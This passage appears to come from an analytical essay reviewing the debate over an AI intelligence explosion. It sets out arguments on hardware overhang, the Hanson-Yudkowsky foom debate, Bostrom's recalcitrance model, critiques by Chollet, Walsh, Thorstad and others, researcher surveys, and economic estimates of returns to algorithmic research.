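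Sandberg (2010) notes in *Why early singularities are softer* that since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This suggests that progress in AI depended on rare new ideas, which extra researchers do little to speed up. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

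If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, someone will build the first one as soon as any computer can run it. That computer will be about the largest anyone can afford, so there will be little capacity to spare for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the last obstacle, chips will keep improving past the necessary level, and by the time someone finds the right program, the world will have far more computing power than the program needs. Sandberg calls this surplus a *hardware overhang*.

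If the power of affordable computers doubles every two years and the program is written twenty years after the hardware could have run it, the surplus is about a thousandfold. The owner could run a thousand copies, a much larger version, or a faster one. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, stressed the gain in speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it exists there may be enough hardware to run AIs "at far more than human speeds".

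Shulman and Sandberg claim that such an explosion would be sharper, not that it would be likelier. Their comparison applies only if an explosion happens, and slow progress in software is no reason to expect one. But a surplus could make progress very fast for a while even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that one AI would need a year to double its own efficiency, and that each further doubling would take 50% longer than the last. If a thousand copies work a thousand times as fast as one, the first doubling takes about nine hours, and the first 17 take about two years in total. The 18th takes about a year, as long as the first would have taken without the surplus. Progress slows throughout, so this is not an explosion in the sense used here, but the first 17 doublings improve efficiency by a factor of about 130,000. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a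 thousand copies do a thousand times the work, which Sandberg's own remark about the 10,000 researchers gives some reason to doubt.

Current AI has features of both scenarios. Companies train their most capable models on very large and expensive computers, as in the hardware-limited case. But training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. If a company trained a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needed ten chips to run, it could start 10,000 copies on the day training ended. So there can be surplus hardware for running copies even if no chips were idle beforehand.

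Yudkowsky gave another reason why a hardware-limited start might not be gentle. An AI that needs an enormous computer to think at a moderate pace probably has poor algorithms, so it has more to gain from better ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also considers an explosion that would not depend on a hardware surplus, since it would come from getting more out of existing chips.

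### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky resumed their 1996 disagreement in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.) Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights could let one project get far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many small improvements spread across an economy.

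Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another and to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do improve one another, Hanson wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

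Hanson's best real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But their tools did not make them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

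Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part, because the team could improve its computers but not its members' brains. He argued that the same limit had held throughout history. Animals did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and people invented science without rebuilding their brains. An AI that understood and rewrote its own code would improve the thing that makes the improvements. He answered the objection that each step might need exponentially more work than the last by arguing that natural selection had produced humans under roughly constant pressure, without taking exponentially longer over each step.

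This reply gives some reason to doubt that the difficulty of improving intelligence rises very quickly, but it doesn't show much more than that. Yudkowsky later called a similar summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified" and warned against assuming that what is hard for evolution is also hard for engineers.

Hanson answered that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, as Yudkowsky's theory holds, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with inventions like writing and science. He did not think they did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He added that an AI could be fully able to rewrite itself and still lack the wisdom to do so usefully. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the rate at which designs and knowledge improve, not growth in population or output. The distinction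 is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to check against history.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide whether one project could dominate. Hanson argued that the best competitor gains a larger lead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and a smaller one when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. In 2013 he compared one project dominating to human evolution, and competitors keeping pace to modern trade. Human ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because the chimpanzees could not copy their genes. Countries do copy each other's technology, which is partly why China was growing at about 8 per cent a year while Australia grew at 3. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner, but he moved significantly towards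 Hanson's view because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their programmers sharing ideas.

Hanson's gradual alternative would still be fast. According to Hutter, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He thought it might double every month or even every week after the next such change. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about four thousandfold in a year. So the two men disagreed more about where the growth would happen and what would cause it than about whether it could be fast.

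### Yudkowsky on returns to thinking

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried to turn his position into something that others could test. His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes three outcomes.

In an "intelligence fizzle", returns fall so quickly that reinvesting them adds almost nothing. If the gain from work is its base-10 logarithm, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain to only 3.0013, and the next round hardly changes it. In an "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth moves smoothly to a faster rate. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

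The delay between making an improvement and reinvesting it can matter as much as the size of the return. The reaction in the Chicago reactor grew slowly because it could not grow without the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that a slower process released late. With the same multiplication from the fast neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky compares building a chip factory to waiting for the late neutrons, and says an AI can use an improvement to its own code almost at once.

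This is one reason he had given up his youthful idea of a recursive Moore's law. He now thought faster chips were unlikely to be a key factor, and he expected better algorithms to matter more. Clock rates had stalled, and an AI would prefer improvements that did not require new factories. He still expected AIs to think very fast at some point, because processors already carry out successive steps far faster than a brain can.

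He thought fast thinking was valuable because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. He thought human science benefits far more from another decade than from more scientists. There were many more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he saw no matching increase in progress. By this reasoning, running an AI ten times faster would be worth more than running ten times as many copies. He admitted that he was judging most fields as an outsider. He also suspected that bureaucracy wastes much of the effort of additional scientists, in which case copies of an AI might work together better than scientists do.

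One objection is that fast minds would have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky accepted this for particle physics and astronomy, where scientists already compete for time on the equipment. But he pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time limits their work more than instruments do. This is a reasonable point about laboratories run at human speed. However, running equipment around the clock instead of eight hours a day can at most triple its output, so researchers a thousand times faster would soon be waiting for it.

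He hoped that an AI could escape this limit by working out how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins from a laboratory, and using them to build much faster tools. He suggested that if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular machinery might follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but no such machinery followed. Solving that problem was not enough by itself, though his scenario has not been fully tested because there was no superintelligence to use the result.

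### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought much of this together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separates three ways in which a system could far surpass human minds:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
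- **Collective superintelligence** joins a large number of lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one across many fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, perhaps in the way that humans are cleverer than other animals.

A gain in efficiency can contribute to any of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), since a program's owner can use it to run the program faster, run more copies or run a more capable program. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually invent the others, so in the long run it might not matter which came first. In the short run he ranked quality highest, because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve directly in any practical amount of time.

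A 1999 chess game gives some idea of how much adding more thinkers can help. More than 50,000 people played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over the internet, choosing their moves by vote with advice from several strong young players. According to Yudkowsky, they played far better than the best of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. He had been reading their online discussions during the game, which makes the result less informative. Copies of an AI would have an advantage over the crowd, since every copy could be as skilled as the best one.

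Bostrom also gave a formula for how fast a system improves:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. The effort comes partly from people and partly from the system itself. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else.

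The crossover need not be dramatic by itself. Suppose that people supply a constant 10 units of effort, the system starts at zero intelligence and supplies one unit of effort for each point it gains, and recalcitrance stays at 10. The system gains one point in the first year or so. It reaches the crossover after about seven years, when its intelligence is 10 and it gains about two points a year. After another seven years, its intelligence is 30 and it gains four points a year. Total effort grows exponentially throughout, with no jump at the crossover.

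Growth can be faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls. The next table leaves out human effort, so effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. In each case, the first doubling takes a year.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| stays the same | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| halves | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

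In the top row, the extra intelligence only makes up for the extra difficulty, so the system gains the same amount every year. The middle row shows exponential growth. The bottom row reaches infinity after 24 months.

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might well be low around human level. A hardware overhang would let a system grow by spreading to idle computers. It could also learn quickly by reading what people have already written. These are reasons to expect a burst of improvement, but a system can make each of these gains only once.

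To show how an explosion could last, he used a case in which roughly constant design effort doubles the capacity of systems every 18 months, as he thought had happened historically. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must halve each time capacity doubles. Once the system supplies the effort itself, growth follows the bottom row of the table.

But the effort behind such trends was growing too. If effort doubled whenever capacity did, recalcitrance was constant, and the same history supports only the middle row. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay that uses Bostrom's terms, cites a study of industries with exponentially falling costs, which found that production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. If production is a fair measure of effort, recalcitrance was rising in those industries, and a system that faced the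 same rise while improving itself would take longer for each doubling than for the one before. A central complaint in Thorstad's later paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), is that Bostrom and Chalmers both rely on unsupported assumptions about growth.

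## 2008 to 2025: the main objections and the replies

Some critics doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion because they thought AI was too narrow or brittle to do research. Progress since then has resolved most of those objections. Others argued that improvement gets harder as it goes on, or that research has to wait for things other than thinking. These objections would apply however capable the AI was.

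### Thinking and experimenting

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that "not much" would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He used "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, he argued, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to run the experiments, and those on living cells take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations are faster, but researchers have to check them against the real process, which takes as long as it did before. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science, perhaps by a lot, but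 he denied that the discoveries would come within hours or days.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, starts with inventions people could have made much earlier. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. So at least some progress is delayed because nobody has had the idea yet. The reply also lists ways to get experimental results sooner: running each experiment faster or more efficiently, running many at once, and choosing better ones. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another would need a thousand to learn.

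Choosing better experiments is the most interesting of these because it distinguishes faster thinking from better algorithms. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments.

| Researchers | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Think 100 times faster | 2 days | 6 months | about 6 months |
| Also need only a tenth of the experiments | 2 days | 18 days | about 20 days |

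Thinking a hundred times faster only doubles the project's pace, as Kelly would expect. Better judgement about what to test makes the project 18 times faster than it was at the start. The figure of ten experiments instead of a thousand is a guess, because nobody knows how many better judgement could save. But Kelly's argument clearly weakens the case for faster thinking more than the case for better judgement.

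The objection that experiments limit the speed of research weakens hopes of curing ageing more than it weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, which would begin with AI research. AI experiments are computations, and better software can make them finish sooner. But they still take time and use scarce chips, so a version of the objection still applies, with chips rather than cells as the limit. This version doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

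Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He compared the singularity to domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people had also found easy to imagine. He is right that imagining something is no evidence for it, but Good had proposed a mechanism, and answering him requires showing where it fails. Since about 2012, companies have made large gains on a wide range of tasks by training broadly similar neural networks on far more chips. Processing power needed the right algorithms first, but with them it has solved many more problems than one would expect from Pinker's remark.

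### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get the software by working out how the brain thinks, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of what they called the "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of argument maps, quotes their explanation that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, and that breakthroughs do come but not on a predictable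 schedule.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He estimated that the human genome holds about 50 million bytes once you remove the repetition, and only part of that describes the brain. The brain's basic design must therefore be much simpler than its trillions of connections suggest. This is a good reason to think that the design has a fairly short description, but such a description can be very hard to find.

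Kurzweil's other evidence is about algorithms. The German mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. So software can improve faster than hardware, even in a field mathematicians had already studied for decades. But this was only one problem, and people made the improvements, so it doesn't show that better software speeds up the search for still better software.

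Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made the simpler objection that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without any detailed theory of the brain and with only a partial understanding of how the finished networks work. Allen and Greaves had complained that the best medical programs could not infer that a tightrope walker has a good sense of balance, an inference any current chatbot can make.

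Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" is harder to dismiss than the forecast they based on it. Knowledge may well become harder to extend as it grows, in AI as in other fields. But as AI Impacts points out, Allen and Greaves give no measurements of how quickly this happens, and without those nobody can tell whether the effect is strong enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

### S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology trends, accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the start of an S-curve for an exponential. On an S-curve, growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly observe in their standard AI textbook that improvement in a particular technology tends to accelerate for a while and then flatten out.

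Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses world population as an example of accelerating growth that later slowed. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the historical figures to a curve that would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. That date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

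Early data can't show where an S-curve's ceiling is. In the simplest kind of S-curve, a quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows 99 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling. At 10 per cent, it still grows 90 per cent as fast. Modis is right that a long run of exponential growth doesn't prove that the growth will continue, but for the same reason, the general tendency towards S-curves doesn't show that the growth is about to stop.

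Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This pattern held for the price of computing for most of a century, but not for clock rates, which have risen little since 2004.

Modis wrote in 2021 that no milestone comparable to the transistor or the discovery of DNA had appeared in the previous twenty years, though an exponential trend would have produced five. This is evidence against Kurzweil's view, but I would not put much weight on such a count whichever side it favoured.

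Such counts depend heavily on who picks the milestones, and recent events have had little time to prove their importance.

An S-curve is also compatible with an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. Even the chain reaction in an atomic bomb levels off. At the recent rate, algorithmic efficiency improves about 16-fold in three years. If AI systems achieved that gain in three months and progress then levelled off, it would be both an S-curve and an explosion. The objection rules out endless growth, which few people expect, but doesn't establish how much growth would come first.

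### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that a better brain achieves little by itself. Most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve an important problem, and what people can do depends largely on the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. On this view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and a single clever machine could not take over that process any more than a single clever person could.

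Chollet then argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science is one example, because it produces knowledge and instruments that help scientists do more science. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than it had in 1920. He thought progress had not sped up much because bottlenecks appear, communication gets harder as a field grows, and each discovery takes more work than the last.

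In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky argued that human brains differ only slightly, so comparing people reveals little about what a much better brain could do. He compared humans with chimpanzees instead. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as humans, and people have raised some of them at home, but they have never built a rocket. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. On science, he repeated his argument from the debate with Hanson that scientists cannot redesign their own brains.

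The chimpanzee comparison is a strong answer to the claim that better brains achieve little. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example, because Go has fixed rules and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. An AI that improves at research has to be able to test whether its ideas work, and Chollet is right that the answer has to come from outside the system. Most of current models' knowledge also comes from human writing, as he would have predicted. But they too have access to civilisation's accumulated knowledge, and a company can run many thousands of copies, so the comparison with one isolated genius no longer fits.

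Chollet's claim about linear progress depends on the choice of scale. Science also produced exponential growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys during the twentieth century. On that measure, exponentially growing effort produced exponentially growing results. If the results could do the research, the outcome would depend on whether effort or results grew faster. Chollet's history of physics can't settle this question, because nobody has a unit for the importance of a discovery.

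### Walsh and the limits of computation

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six reasons for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He allowed that machines might become more intelligent than people, but thought people would probably have to do most of the work of getting them there.

"The Singularity May Never Be Near" (Walsh, 2017) repeats some familiar objections, including diminishing returns and the argument that a dog that thought much faster still couldn't play chess. It also makes a newer objection, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A program can learn to translate better without getting any better at designing translation programs. That was true of nearly all AI in 2017. The objection is weaker now that companies use general models to write code and run machine-learning experiments,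 which are the skills needed to improve models.

Walsh also saw nothing special about human intelligence that would make it a tipping point. He is right that nature gives no reason to expect a sudden change there. But the threshold matters in practice, because people currently do the research and an AI that matches them can replace them.

His most distinctive argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it gets larger. If a problem consists of yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, each additional choice doubles the work. A computer that can try about a trillion combinations can handle 40 choices, and one a million times faster can handle only 60. Exponentially better hardware therefore brings only steady progress on such problems. No computer can solve certain other problems in general, such as predicting whether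 an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Faster machines barely help here, but better algorithms might. If somebody finds a method in which each additional choice adds only 10 per cent to the work, the original computer can handle about 290 choices. Most computer scientists believe that for many important problems, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. But the cases people need to solve are often easier than the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is one of these hard problems, and in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An AI also needs to find only a better design for its successor, not the best possible one, and human engineers have repeatedly found better designs.

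Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, had earlier made a similar argument with a calculation. Suppose that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a team of people builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. Naam calculated that this AI could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But this conflicts with the starting assumption, because the less intelligent team had already built a mind as intelligent as the AI. In the same time, the AI could do twice the team's work, which is enough to design a mind about 41 per cent more intelligent than itself, even starting from nothing. If each machine also builds on the previous design, intelligence keeps rising by roughly the same amount in every generation, without an explosion, as it does in Bostrom's model when recalcitrance doubles along with intelligence.

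*The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, examines all six of Walsh's arguments and is reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. Yampolskiy reached conclusions similar to Walsh's but considered a singularity more likely. That seems a fair assessment of the complexity argument, which rules out an AI that can solve everything and gives a good reason not to expect much from speed alone.

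### Thorstad on sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that rapid growth in AI's intelligence would continue until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Few things have grown that fast for that long, so he thinks anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, so his case doesn't weaken as AI improves.

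Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each new catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

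An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas become much harder to find, as long as each idea adds enough to the capacity for finding the next. This makes the chip figures less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while research effort grew 18-fold. If chips had been doing the research, and three million times as many transistors had supplied just 18 times as much research effort, Moore's law would have continued at the same pace with no additional people. If they had supplied more, it would have sped up. The figures for drug research look far worse, but drugs can't be used to design more drugs. Researchers can try to measure whether AI algorithms are more like chips in this respect.

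Thorstad would answer that more hardware does not mean proportionally more intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anybody would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

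Part of this pattern comes from the way people measure performance. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade makes linear progress in its rating and exponential progress in its odds. Neither scale measures how much better the program would be at research. Thorstad reasonably asks advocates to define intelligence before they claim that it will grow a thousandfold. Economic models count research labour instead, so they don't need a definition, but they assume that twice as many AI researchers do about twice as much research.

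Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) make roughly that assumption in *Rebooting the singularity*. In an online discussion of their draft, a commenter objected that copies of one AI would all have the same ideas and blind spots, whereas each new human colleague brings a different background. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a company could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and work on different problems. A company that kept hiring people instead would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that the first few copies of Ava would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both are probably right over some range, and they disagree about where that range ends. The commenter's objection is stronger against faster thinking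 and larger numbers of copies than against better algorithms, which also change the researcher.

Thorstad argues that a bottleneck can hold up a whole process, as slow memory holds up a fast processor. This is a real limit, but if only a tenth of the work stays slow, the whole can still become almost ten times faster, and researchers would work on the slow tenth. The physical limits he cites, such as transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, apply to hardware, as Hawkins's did. For software, he suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best possible, since people have worked on them for so long. But the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which makes this hard to believe of the recent past, though it doesn't show how much improvement is still possible.

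Thorstad is most persuasive when he answers the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that large gains would continue. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer, which suggests that design ability doesn't always increase with intelligence.

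Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress are also weak. Thorstad accepts that an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but points out that humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. He accepts that one clever insight might produce a superintelligence, but finds no evidence that this is likely. Bostrom's historical argument also treats a period of rapidly growing effort as if effort had been constant. These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish that an explosion would be sustained, but they do not show that it would stop.

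In part of their reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the hypothesis escapes most of the objections and is nearly as worrying as the strong one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the same criticisms, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but calls it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities substantially in a short time. Thorstad argues against growth by many orders of magnitude. An explosion that compresses a few years of progress into a few months needs much less growth, so his demand for extraordinary evidence applies to it with less force.

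### What rising spending can show

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) went further than Thorstad and claimed that the recent record refutes the feedback argument. El Louadi reasoned that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less human effort and compute than the one before. Instead, yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over much of the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

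The test scores are poor evidence because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent in 2023, so a perfect successor could have gained only about 14 points. El Louadi also presents a graph on which AI progress follows a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of training compute, using a known relationship between compute and a model's errors, and not from test results. The line would have been smooth however much AI had contributed to the research.

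The rise in spending supports Burtsev's more modest point that outside money and chips can produce rapid progress on their own. If spending grows fivefold and the pace of progress stays the same, each improvement costs five times as much.

Neither fact shows that the feedback is too weak for an explosion. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes one and a half times as much research as the last, and that people do nearly all of it. A company then has to increase its research effort by half after every doubling to keep up the pace, and its accounts look like the ones El Louadi describes. If AI then takes over all the research, and twice the labour does twice the research, progress speeds up without any further rise in spending. As with faster chips, progress would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

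When improvements become cheaper, companies can even spend more on them, because they get more for their money. El Louadi's remaining evidence was that no AI had sustained its own improvement and that people had originated every major new architecture of 2023 to 2025. Both points described the AI of the time. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of AI research, though sustained improvement without people would be a much stronger result.

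### What researchers thought

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In the version they described, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

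| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents considered it unlikely or quite unlikely, and 29 per cent considered it likely or quite likely. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, but not necessarily in how adding researchers affects research progress, so the result is better evidence that they disagree than of which view is correct.

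When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, just over half of respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance of being right, compared with half in the earlier survey. Meanwhile, researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The respondents were not all the same people, but the small change in their view of the argument suggests that most of the doubt about it had never depended on AI remaining weak.

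## 2013 to 2025: measuring the returns to better algorithms

Allen and Thorstad both argued that improvements get harder to find, but neither measured how quickly this happens in AI software. Between 2013 and 2025, researchers gathered data on how much algorithms had improved and how much research that took. They combined the two to estimate the *returns to research*, or *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the simplest models, when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below one.

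### How fast algorithms improve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published an early collection of figures in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). The report covered game-playing programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems, machine learning, and satisfiability, which means working out whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from better hardware.

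The rates varied widely. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from hardware. Some programs for planning problems doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while the best programs in satisfiability competitions improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. Grötschel's production-planning problem, which Kurzweil used against Allen, is in the collection and may well be famous because its speed-up was so large. Competitions are better evidence, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress will follow.

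Grace could say much less about the research behind these gains. A chess program may have a single author, but nobody records how many hours the author worked or how many ideas came from others. So the report showed that algorithms can improve about as fast as chips, but not how much extra research each further improvement takes.

### Moore's law and the wider economy

Thorstad's figure of an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They also found that research effort across the American economy grew much faster than productivity.

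Ideas got harder to find both in chips and in the whole economy, but r is very different. From 1971 to 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. In the whole economy, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Chips are therefore far above the threshold for acceleration, and the economy is far below it.

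These figures also depend on how one counts research. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed the data and could not rule out that research, measured this way, had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that the data can't show whether one caused the other. Earlier critics had argued that the Moore's law result changes with the choice of measure.

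### Jones's equation

Most estimates of r use an equation that the American economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research makes a whole economy more productive:

*growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β*

- *A* is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency.
- *I* is the amount of research per year.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how well research adds up when more people do it at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
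- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research can produce.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant that depends on the units.

Suppose that people do the research, and that efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. This means that λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, or:

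*r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I*

Economists can therefore estimate r from history, before AI has taken over any of the research.

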